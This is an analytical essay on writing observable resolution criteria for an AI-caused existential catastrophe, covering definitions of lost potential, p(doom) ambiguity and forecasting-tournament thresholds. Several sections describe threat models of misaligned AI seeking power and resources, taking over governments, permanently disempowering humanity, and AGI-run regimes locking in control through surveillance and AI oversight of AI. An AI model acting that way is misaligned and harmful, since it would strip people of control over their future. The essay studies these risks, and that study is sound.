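# Observable tests for a civilisation-ending catastrophe caused by AI

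## What outcome is being tested, and why does it need an observable test?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or permanently and drastically reduces it. The clearest case is human extinction, but the term also covers futures in which people survive but can never regain what they lost, such as a collapse with no recovery or a world whose inhabitants no longer have any say in its future. Many people now give a probability that artificial intelligence will cause such an event. Few state what an outside observer would have to see to agree that it had happened, which makes it hard to know what outcome their probability refers to.

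### The definitions

The usual definitions come from two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called a risk existential if its bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes horrors that humanity could outlive, such as a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, one of his examples. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) quotes two later versions. Bostrom's, from 2013, covers premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential "for desirable future development". Ord's shorter version, from 2020, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two as essentially equivalent, since a species that dies out has lost its potential too. People who work on AI have adopted the idea with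 little change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*, for instance, uses almost the same words as Bostrom's 2002 paper and gives human extinction as an example.

"Humanity" here includes more than *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants evolved into another species, or were replaced by successors with minds as rich as ours, Greaves would not count that alone as a catastrophe. The number of living *Homo sapiens* would still fall to zero, so even a headcount, the simplest test, does not quite match the definition.

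Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers for ever, and "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime holds everyone in extremely constrained lives.

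For AI in particular, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also lists extinction and irreversible collapse as endpoints, but its third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. This could happen while people stay alive and prosperous. It could also happen without a disaster to mark the date, as institutions hand over one decision after another until nobody can take them back.

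Ord's dystopia and this disempowerment only partly overlap. A human dictator could run the dystopia with no AI in charge, and an AI could run a comfortable world in which people lack nothing except control. The difference matters for test design because population registers and economic statistics would show extinction or a collapse, at least for as long as someone kept them, but both could look excellent in the comfortable world.

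### Unaligned AI

An AI system is unaligned (many writers prefer "misaligned") when it pursues goals that its makers or humanity did not intend and would not endorse. Ord told Fitch that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own destiny because of their intelligence and ability to learn and cooperate. A system that outperformed people at almost every task would put that control in doubt, and it could do so without hating anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help a system achieve other objectives, so it might acquire them at human expense. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power.

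Some people think the danger is likely and close. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on alignment, thinks the chance that humans do not have another decade is "more than 50%". Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'* reports both his estimate and critics' reply that such predictions are speculative. The two sides could still agree on what would prove Soares right.

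### What a resolution criterion contains

Forecasting sites and tournaments settle each question by a resolution criterion, a written rule that fixes in advance which observations make the answer yes and which make it no. For example, a site might ask whether a single earthquake will kill at least 10,000 people before 1 January 2030. The *event* is an earthquake that kills people, and the *threshold* is 10,000 deaths. If an earthquake strikes on 30 December 2029, injured people may go on dying after the *deadline*, so a careful author specifies which deaths count. The rule also has to define which *causes* of death count, because a tsunami may drown more people than falling buildings kill, and disease may follow in the camps. The author also names a *source of evidence*, because governments and outside researchers can publish different tolls for the same disaster. An *adjudicator*, often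 the site's staff and sometimes a panel, reads the source, applies the rule and announces the answer.

The claim "unaligned AI destroys humanity's long-term potential" is harder to test. Potential has no agreed unit, so the threshold can't be stated as a number. A deadline can fix when the loss must begin, but nobody can confirm that the loss is permanent until long after the deadline. The test also has to distinguish an AI pursuing its own ends from people using AI against one another. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as different mechanisms, any of which might contribute to the same outcome. The records needed to judge the claim might not survive, and if humanity went extinct, the adjudicator wouldn't either.

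A good criterion also has to make the outcome observable by a third party. Two informed people with different values should reach the same verdict from the same evidence, even if they disagree about whether the outcome is bad. Greaves notes that some philosophers think humanity's early extinction would be a net good because of what humans do to other species. One of them and someone appalled by that view could still agree, from the same population count, on how many people were left. But even if they agree on all the facts, they may disagree about whether humanity has lost most of the value of its future.

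*Democratising Risk* extends this criticism to the whole field, arguing that a definition based on loss of value ties the study of existential risk to one group's values. It proposes studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. A test that counts deaths or lost income still depends on values, because somebody chose what to count. But whoever writes the rule makes that choice once, openly and before the evidence arrives, and an adjudicator can apply the rule without agreeing with the choice.

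Requiring an observable test rules out verdicts that depend on the adjudicator's own idea of a good future. It does not demand certainty, and it allows honest disputes about the facts, which more or better evidence could narrow.

### What a bare "10%" leaves open

These estimates are informally called p(doom), the probability of doom. In September 2026, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) were rising after a warning from the AI company Anthropic. According to Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the company's head of alignment science had written that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". This is more specific than most such statements because it names an event (everyone dead) and a deadline (about September 2036). But a few lines later, Shendruk restates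 it as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, about six years earlier.

In the same month, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, published the results of a December 2024 survey with 1,489 respondents. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the median answer was also 10% and the mean was 18%, but the question covered extinction *or* permanent and severe disempowerment. A respondent who assigned 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment would match the median and appear to agree with the Anthropic researcher, but would consider extinction less than a tenth as likely as the researcher does.

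Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of published estimates, groups the people it quotes by the question they were answering. It identifies at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on which outcomes count as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, presented a scale of scenarios running from a catastrophe of suffering, through extinction and bloodless AI takeover, to a world where everyone gains but inequality grows. It asked for the mildest scenario that still counted as doom. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not count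 disempowerment. One participant put disempowerment without mass loss of life at 60% and a catastrophe with mass loss of life much lower. This person could report a p(doom) above 60% or far below it, depending on whether doom includes disempowerment. Twenty-one volunteers on one forum cannot show how common either usage is among forecasters generally, but their answers show that people who often discuss the subject use the word both ways.

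People who have different events in mind can therefore give the same probability while disagreeing about AI, or different probabilities while agreeing. Some gaps are too wide for this to matter much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero, and they surely disagree about AI, not just about what a word means. But if one person says 5% and another says 30%, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about AI without knowing which event each of them means.

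The same vagueness spoils bets. Suppose two people bet money on "doom by 2050", which one thinks is 10% likely and the other 1%. In 2050, eight billion well-fed people live under an AI government that none of them can remove. The first person claims to have won, but the second objects that nobody died. They didn't agree on a rule for deciding what counts as doom, so they can't settle the bet or use it to show that either of them was a bad forecaster.

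A vaguely defined outcome also makes it harder for forecasters to learn. They normally improve by comparing their past probabilities with what happened, which requires a yes or no answer to each question. Ord told Fitch that existential risks rule out trial and error, since humanity would get no next time. Forecasters must instead rely on evidence that arrives beforehand, and the same evidence can affect estimates of different events differently. If governments began letting AI systems make laws that no legislature could repeal, an estimate of disempowerment should rise sharply, while an estimate of extinction within the decade might hardly move. A forecaster who has only ever given a figure for "doom" could respond in either way and look consistent. Ord wrote in *The precipice* that he would "love to be pinned down" by numbers so that others could see where he was wrong, but they can do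 so only if he also specifies the event each number refers to.

### Easy to check, or wide enough

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, call the obvious test, extinction alone, "fairly crisp" and like that it is easy to understand, but they object that it misses too much. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans die. An adjudicator using an extinction test would answer no until the last humans died, then answer yes and name the volcano as the cause. Both the date and the cause would be wrong, because humanity lost its future when the regime took hold.

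Bostrom's definition handles that case but has difficulty with one in which the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it would be wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, but very odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, since the loss was then not permanent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. If the regime leaves a 1% chance of escape to the future humanity would otherwise have had, and life under it is worth nothing, about 99% of the expected value is lost, so this counts as an existential catastrophe.

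This covers almost everything people fear, but to apply it an adjudicator would have to determine the 1%, the "nothing", and how well history would have gone without the regime. No instrument measures any of these, and two informed people could disagree on all of them. The evidence may also be unavailable. Greaves, for example, describes a dictatorship whose permanence is known only to its inner core.

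Some measures fall in between. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post, criticises the term for its ambiguity. A commenter on the post suggested forecasting the chance of extinction itself, of a given fall in world population, economic output or a democracy index, or of one of these three staying below its old peak for a certain time. All of these are far easier to check than lost potential, and later questions have attached definite numbers to some of them. But they can also miss a catastrophe or falsely indicate one. Output could keep growing under an AI government that nobody chose, and population could stay below its peak for a century because people wanted smaller families.

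Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise talking about extinction risk whenever that narrower term will do. It often will for an asteroid, but for AI it would leave the poll participant who gave the 60% estimate with no test for most of what they expect to go wrong.

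## Can lost potential, or a permanent loss, be observed?

A count of survivors could show that humanity had gone extinct, but people who fear AI also fear outcomes that no count would reveal. In a 2024 paper in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, Greaves compares four definitions of catastrophe. One covers only extinction. The others depend on the value an event actually destroys, the value it could be expected to destroy, or the potential it destroys. She wants to clarify the options and thinks reasonable people can choose differently among them. But an adjudicator could not apply even a clear definition if it depended on facts that nobody can find out.

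### Extinction and realised value

Even extinction requires some interpretation. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so Greaves restricts the definition to *premature* extinction. Calling an extinction premature means claiming that humanity would otherwise have lasted longer. Nobody would doubt that claim if AI killed eight billion healthy people in 2040.

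Whatever replaces us is harder to judge. Greaves counts successors with minds as rich as ours as continuing "humanity", so an observer who found machines running an Earth without people would have to work out whether the machines felt anything. She adds that even machines that felt nothing might go on to create large numbers of beings who live well, so the observer would also need to know what the machines were going to create. A forecasting question can avoid both problems by counting only living humans.

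Realised value is much harder to check. On this approach, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The adjudicator would need to know how the whole future turned out and how it would have turned out without the event. Nobody can know the full outcome until the future is over, and nobody can ever observe the alternative history. People can still estimate how likely it is that an event was an existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship seems 99% likely to last, its takeover is 99% likely to have been one, but nobody living under it can be certain.

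The approach also counts some odd events as existential catastrophes. Greaves gives the example of helping someone across a road, which slightly changes who meets whom, and therefore who is later born, and so leads to a permanent tyranny a century later. She thinks it is strange but perhaps harmless to call the help an existential catastrophe, since nobody could have acted on it. It would be a nuisance for an adjudicator, who has to name and date an event. One remedy would be to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the drownings were part of the Boxing Day tsunami. Greaves rejects this because most of what humanity loses in an existential catastrophe is lost in the centuries afterwards.

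A definition of existential catastrophe can be free of value judgements and still depend on a future that nobody has seen. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a paper on the ethics of very large populations, defines an existential catastrophe as any near-future event that would drastically reduce the future population of human-originating civilisation. Two people with opposite moral views could accept that wording. But it would cover an event that stopped humanity from ever settling other planets, even if people went on living on Earth for a very long time, and a census taken the day after that event would show no change.

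### Expected value, and how to suppose that something happens

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid waiting for the end of history by defining the catastrophe as a loss of expected value. They add that they have objective probabilities in mind, but don't explain how anyone would find them. Greaves takes up the problem at length. In simplified notation, her test is

$$V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}} > \alpha \times (V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{extinct}})$$

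Here $V_{\text{before}}$ is the expected value of the future on the evidence available before the event. $V_{\text{after}}$ is the expected value supposing the event happens, and $V_{\text{extinct}}$ is the expected value supposing humanity dies out at once and painlessly. The fraction $\alpha$ sets how large the loss must be. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

She prefers *evidential* probabilities, meaning those that a body of evidence supports even if nobody has worked them out. People with different evidence can therefore apply the same definition correctly and disagree. An engineer who built a dictator's surveillance system might have reason to think a coup would be permanent, while a citizen has reason to think it would fail within a year.

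A fall in well-informed people's estimates of humanity's prospects is not a reliable test for a permanent loss. Extinction would leave nobody to make an estimate. Estimates would also mislead in a case that Greaves calls Secret lock-in, where AI has made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow but only the regime's inner core knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and reasonably goes on hoping, so their estimates do not fall when the potential is lost. If they discovered the truth decades later, their estimates would collapse only then, long after the takeover that caused the loss.

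Getting the date right requires distinguishing two ways of supposing that something happens. In *conditioning*, one supposes learning that the event happened, and updates every probability on which that information bears. In *imaging*, one supposes that the world is changed so that the event happens, which alters whatever the event would cause and leaves everything else as likely as before. For example, hearing a smoke alarm makes a fire more likely, which is conditioning. But alarms don't start fires, so if one imagines somebody setting off the alarm, the chance of a fire doesn't change, which is imaging.

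Suppose the people in Secret lock-in put the chance that the regime is permanent at 10%. If they condition on finding proof of permanence, that chance rises to nearly 100%, most of the expected value disappears, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. If they image on finding proof, the chance stays at 10%, because finding proof doesn't make a regime permanent. In the other 90% of cases, the supposed proof is misleading. The discovery then doesn't reduce expected value, and the takeover is still the catastrophe. Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she grants that one could accept the other answer. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry that, if the definition uses people's own expectations, learning that the universe is much smaller than they thought could be an existential catastrophe.

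Imaging still leaves a problem for an adjudicator who assesses a catastrophe after it has happened. Greaves asks what someone in 2023 should say about a permanent totalitarian takeover that happened in 2010 and that everyone has known about since. The takeover is already part of the evidence, so supposing that it happens changes nothing, and the expected loss is zero. The obvious fix is to use the evidence from just before the takeover. An adjudicator would then have to reconstruct what people had reason to believe in 2009, which would be much easier if somebody had recorded an estimate and the reasons for it at the time.

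Greaves also considers chances that don't depend on what anyone knows. We say that a fair coin has a half chance of landing heads even if the exact positions of its atoms already determine how it will land, and President Kennedy could speak in the same sense of the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. On this version, a catastrophe occurs when the chance of a good future drops sharply, whether or not anyone notices. This version dates Secret lock-in correctly without imaging. However, it is unclear which theory should supply the chances, since psychology and political science might give different ones. The adjudicator would also need to know about the regime's AI, which the inner core is hiding.

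### Two readings of "potential"

Most published definitions refer to potential, and Ord deliberately left open how to measure it. Carlsmith quotes him suggesting that potential could be the value of the best future still open to humanity, or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

If potential means the best future still possible, almost nothing reduces it. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. Carlsmith objects that a totalitarian regime or a ruling AI could still bring about an excellent future if it wanted to, in the same sense that he could jump out of a window. An adjudicator using this definition would almost never conclude that a catastrophe had occurred.

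The best-policy reading has the opposite problem with probability, because it assumes people will do what they almost certainly won't. If every soldier and official disobeyed on the same morning, most dictatorships would fall, so on this reading a people under dictatorship has high potential. Greaves rejects the reading because lock-in is a catastrophe precisely when nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy.

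An AI takeover might be different, since a regime with no human soldiers has none who could disobey. Even the best human policy might then achieve very little, in which case humanity's potential would be lost on this reading too. But Ord intends "humanity" to include any new moral agents that we create. If the ruling AI systems qualify, their choices are among humanity's choices, so the best policy includes their deciding to rule well, and the potential is intact. Whether potential had been lost would therefore depend on whether the AI systems were moral agents, which nobody knows how to test.

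Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same as expected value. If she is right, an adjudicator has no quantity to look for apart from expected value.

### One takeover, six verdicts

Suppose that AI systems take control of the world's governments in 2040, lowering the chance of a good future from 60% to 5%. In 2090, people regain control and the good future arrives. Suppose also that the good future is worth 100 and every other future is worth 0, the same as immediate extinction.

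| Definition | Before the takeover | After it | Is the takeover a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People alive | People alive | No |
| Realised value | 100 at most | 100 in the end | No |
| Expected value | 60 | 5 | Yes, about 92% lost |
| Expected value, if the loss must be permanent | 60 | 5 | Yes on the evidence of 2040, no with hindsight |
| Potential as the best future still open | 100 | 100 | No |
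| Potential as expected value under the best policy | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on two more numbers |

The missing numbers are humanity's chances of success, before and after the takeover, if everyone had acted as well as possible. If these chances fell from 90% to 80%, humanity lost a ninth of its potential. If they fell from 90% to 6%, because the AI systems had so much control that even perfect cooperation would usually have failed, humanity lost about 93% of its potential.

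The verdict on permanence is split because it depends on which date's evidence is used. Greaves proposes checking, for each later date, that the future from then onwards has lost a large fraction of its expected value. The takeover meets this test on the evidence available in 2040, because a good future after 2090, or after 2200, had become very unlikely. Someone judging in 2090 can see that this value hadn't been lost. Greaves would probably use the earlier evidence, since she describes an unlikely escape as a catastrophe followed by an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that greatly increases expected value.

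Cotton-Barratt and Ord adapted the term "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They would count two events in this history, a catastrophe in 2040 and a eucatastrophe in 2090. If the last 5% had vanished in 2060 instead, they would count that as a second catastrophe because it ended the remaining hope, even if nobody's daily life changed.

The "yes" for expected value also depends on whose estimates are used. Someone who puts the later chance at 7% instead of 5% calculates a loss of 88%, which falls short of a 90% threshold. Someone who thinks the other futures are half as good as the good one calculates a fall from 80 to 52.5. That is a loss of about a third, so the takeover doesn't meet even the 50% threshold. The good outcome can't show who was right, because an event with a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty.

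### Why no date proves permanence

Greaves adds permanence to her definition because of a case she admits is unrealistic. A sadist creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, then dies, and history returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction, but the catastrophes that worry people in practice spoil the whole future. Requiring the loss to be permanent excludes the sadist, but it also means that anyone judging whether a catastrophe has occurred must make a claim about every later date.

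Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) examine this claim for their three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Each has a near miss that an observer could mistake for it. People who can no longer reproduce are not yet extinct, and whether they will be depends on biology and on what technology survives. A collapse can last centuries and still end. Recovery, as the paper defines it, requires only enough capacity for a viable civilisation, not the return of today's institutions. People can also hand many decisions to AI while keeping the ability to take them back.

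The length of a collapse does not by itself distinguish the endpoints from the near misses. Suppose world output falls by 95% in 2060 and is still that low in 2160. An observer can report a century without recovery, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the observer can report nothing more. A recovery in 2161 would refute a claim that the loss was permanent, but no length of time without recovery could confirm it. Some forecasting questions replace "never" with a fixed period, in one case a million years. This makes the claim definite, but nobody could wait long enough to check it.

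If experts put the chance of recovery at 1%, that describes their uncertainty, and the loss may still turn out to be temporary. Measuring the damage at one moment doesn't show whether the loss is permanent either. Two societies could have lost equally many people, factories and governments, but if only one has kept its knowledge and its ability to organise, it may be the only one able to rebuild.

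A test that looks for permanence only after a visible disaster would also miss part of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total as

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

where $E$ is reaching any of the three endpoints, $C$ is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if that catastrophe happens. Suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance and $Q$ is 75%. It then contributes 5 percentage points. If gradual disempowerment without any disaster adds another 3, the total is 8%, and an adjudicator who waited for a disaster before asking about permanence would never examine those 3 points. The numbers are only an illustration, since the paper estimates none of them.

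### Lost means of recovery

If waiting can't establish that a loss is permanent, an observer needs an explanation of why it will last. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for one that shows why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. The simplest explanation is that the means of recovery no longer exist.

After a collapse, investigators could check whether the survivors still had skilled people, technical knowledge, working infrastructure and ways to coordinate. Counting experts and equipment would not be enough, because a society can keep both and be unable to bring them together. Backups that look separate may fail together if they all rely on the same communications network. To test for disempowerment, investigators would check whether people could still challenge decisions, change an AI system's objectives or replace the system.

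Investigators can observe whether most of the listed routes to recovery have closed, and two people with different values could reach the same answers. But they can only show that every route on the list has closed, and the survivors may find one that nobody thought of. Humans began without agriculture or writing and invented both, so losing either would not show that their descendants could never reinvent it. The evidence is strongest where recovery depends on something that nobody can recreate. The death of the last human is one example. The death of the last fertile woman is another, unless frozen embryos and the machines to raise them survive.

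People might also stay where they are because they can no longer find out that they are wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that form beliefs partly from one another's reports. A matrix records how much weight each gives to the others' reports, and its spectral radius measures whether repeated exchanges amplify or damp a belief. If the spectral radius is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, at least one participant never does, and under a further mathematical condition nobody does. In a group of 101, it exceeds 1 if the people and the AI give each other's reports more than a tenth of full weight.

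This is unusual because something measurable today implies a permanent result. That implication holds within the model, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* leaves open how forces that pull people away from a shared error would interact with the feedback. Measuring how much people trust AI in one year also can't show how much they will trust it a century later.

### Regimes that could last for millions of years

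A loss might also be permanent because something can enforce it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls theirs the best extended discussion of the subject.

They begin with why past regimes fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, and soldiers joined rebellions. A world government run by AGI would have no foreign enemies and no human soldiers, and its officials would not age. (Ageing may matter less than it seems, since they cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would last only four years longer without it.)

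The institution would store its goals as data, or as whole digital minds that could judge new situations. The chance that random damage altered most copies would fall exponentially with the number of copies it kept. AI staff would carry out the goals, and the institution could test these staff, reset them to an earlier state and have other AI systems supervise them. With no military rival, it could afford to have an AI watch every person. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent. Copies spread around the world would survive local disasters, and power sources that did not need sunlight would keep the institution running through the dark years after an asteroid strike or a supervolcano.

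An observer could look for several of these features within a few years of a takeover. A regime with human guards and a powerful neighbour could fall in familiar ways. If a regime had neither, the observer would have some reason to call the loss permanent without waiting a thousand years.

It is hard to say how strong that reason is. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They define stability as a high probability of lasting, as judged by a hypothetical observer of millions of civilisations like ours, but real observers have watched only one. They also expect that an institution might become stable gradually, first for decades and then for centuries, in which case there would be no clear date on which the future became fixed.

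Finnveden and colleagues' argument is weakest on whether the AI systems' goals would stay the same. Error correction protects data from damage, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from processing the data correctly. An AI that governs for a million years has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals. They admit that they have no argument that identifies and excludes every source of such drift. Their safeguards include having many AI systems vote on a decision and asking freshly restored copies to check it. But voting removes errors only when the voters err independently, and copies of one AI share its flaws in reasoning. Suppose a regime exists to preserve a religion, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that the scriptures require something their founders would have hated. If the argument is persuasive only because of a flaw the copies share, every copy that examines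 it may accept it, including the restored ones.

They reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid dangerous lines of thought, or stop technological and social change altogether. This is why they are more confident about millions of years of stagnation on Earth than about trillions of years in space. The reply is good if a regime already controls everything, but the regime would still have to recognise a dangerous argument before it persuaded people.

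Drift undermines the claim that a regime will always want the same thing, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that humans will never regain control. A regime's goals could keep changing for a million years without it ever wanting to give up power. If humans were disempowered, an observer could therefore be more confident that the loss was permanent than about what the rulers would eventually do with the world.

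The argument also assumes that the builders have learned to give AI the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would probably end up ruling if nobody learned this in time, but they decline to discuss whether its rule would be stable. An AI that took power because its makers could not control its goals would face the same problem with its own successors, and the people it ruled might be unable to tell whether it had solved that problem.

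## How have forecasters turned extinction and collapse into numbers?

Nobody can measure lost potential, so forecasting questions are mostly about quantities a statistical office could report, such as population and economic output. An AI disaster that left more than seven billion people alive could meet one published threshold, while another requires fewer than 5,000 survivors.

### A tenth of humanity, or all but 5,000 people

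The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, gives the two main definitions. A "catastrophe" was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000, so a few thousand people could survive it.

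These were the median forecasts for AI:

| AI causes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe (AI experts) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (superforecasters) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (AI experts) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 100 times their median for extinction by that date, but for 2100 the ratio was less than six. For the experts, the ratio fell from about 17 to 4. The choice between these thresholds therefore matters most when the deadline is close. The ratio may fall because AI might soon help someone build a weapon that kills a tenth of humanity, whereas finding and killing almost everyone would take abilities that AI may acquire only much later.

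Experts and superforecasters also disagreed more about extinction, the stricter outcome, than about catastrophe. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Institute's summary, gives median forecasts for all causes together. The experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was about twice the superforecasters' (20% against 9%), and their median for extinction was six times as high (6% against 1%).

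The threshold of 5,000 survivors probably accounts for some of this. Several teams argued that an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. One team put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about 10,000. If either group survived, the outcome would not count as extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 forecasters gave extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero, though they may not all have thought it impossible. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments.

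The catastrophe test depends as much on its five-year limit as on the 10%. Astral Codex Ten doubts whether anything in recorded history would meet it. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but both took decades. Suppose an AI system killed 2% of humanity every year for 30 years. It would kill about 45% of the population, ignoring births, but never 10% within five years, so an adjudicator would have to rule that no catastrophe had happened.

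The extinction test has no such limit, but its 2100 deadline has a similar effect. The population would have to shrink by about 17% a year on average to fall from eight billion to 5,000 by then. At that rate it would lose well over 10% in five years, so any AI disaster that meets the extinction test also meets the catastrophe test.

### Other places to draw the line

Some thresholds for a "global catastrophe" are far lower. *Extinction of the human species* cites a proposal by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković to set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Ten million is about one person in 800, and the Second World War killed several times that many. Such an event would be terrible, but humanity has recovered from worse, so meeting this threshold would be little evidence that humanity could not recover.

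The forecasting site Metaculus set a threshold between the tournament's two. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. A fall of 95% from eight billion would leave 400 million people, 80,000 times the tournament's limit for extinction. The 241 forecasters collectively put the chance at 45%, with a spread from 13% to 86%.

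That 45% assumes that a catastrophe has already happened, so it is not a probability of doom. It also depends on what people count as a catastrophe. Someone might give a 12% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, 6% that it kills at least half, and 4% that it kills 95%. With the same beliefs about AI, this person should answer 33% if "catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and 67% if it means the death of at least half.

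The 95% refers to a fall in population, whereas the tournament's 10% refers to deaths. If people stopped having children, the population might eventually fall by 95% without AI killing anyone, and the tournament's catastrophe test would not be met.

Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) is a stricter question about the date on which the last human dies, so a single survivor would postpone the answer. The median date from 66 forecasters was March 2046, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2032 to 2101. Since the question assumes extinction, someone who thinks it almost impossible could give the same date as someone who expects it. The last death could also come long after the catastrophe. If AI killed nearly everyone in 2046 and left a few dozen people on an island who were too old to have children, the last of them might die in the 2080s.

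### A million years below a million people

After the tournament, the Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week study in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were "concerned" researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the results can't be generalised to all superforecasters or AI experts.

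The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Any of these outcomes would count:

- humanity goes extinct;
- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100;
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100.

The researchers called the last two "unrecoverable collapse". They also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. In a separate survey, they asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a population below half its 2023 level, and very low human well-being. People could deliberately cause some of these by misusing AI.

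| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Concerned figure divided by sceptic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

For the same 2100 deadline, the sceptics' probability for the widest set of outcomes is more than 60 times their probability for the strictest outcome, while the concerned group's is less than twice as high. A sceptic's probability therefore means very little unless the reader knows the threshold. The threshold affects the concerned group's probabilities less, probably because most of them expected that a misaligned AI that killed very many people would kill everyone.

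Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why sceptics might consider the death of 60% of people more likely than an existential catastrophe. An AI might kill many people because that served some other goal, people in remote places would be hard to kill, and societies might respond successfully to an extreme disaster. But the concerned group's estimate for 60% deaths was still 32 times the sceptics', so the researchers conclude that the two groups disagree about more than whether a very small number of people would survive.

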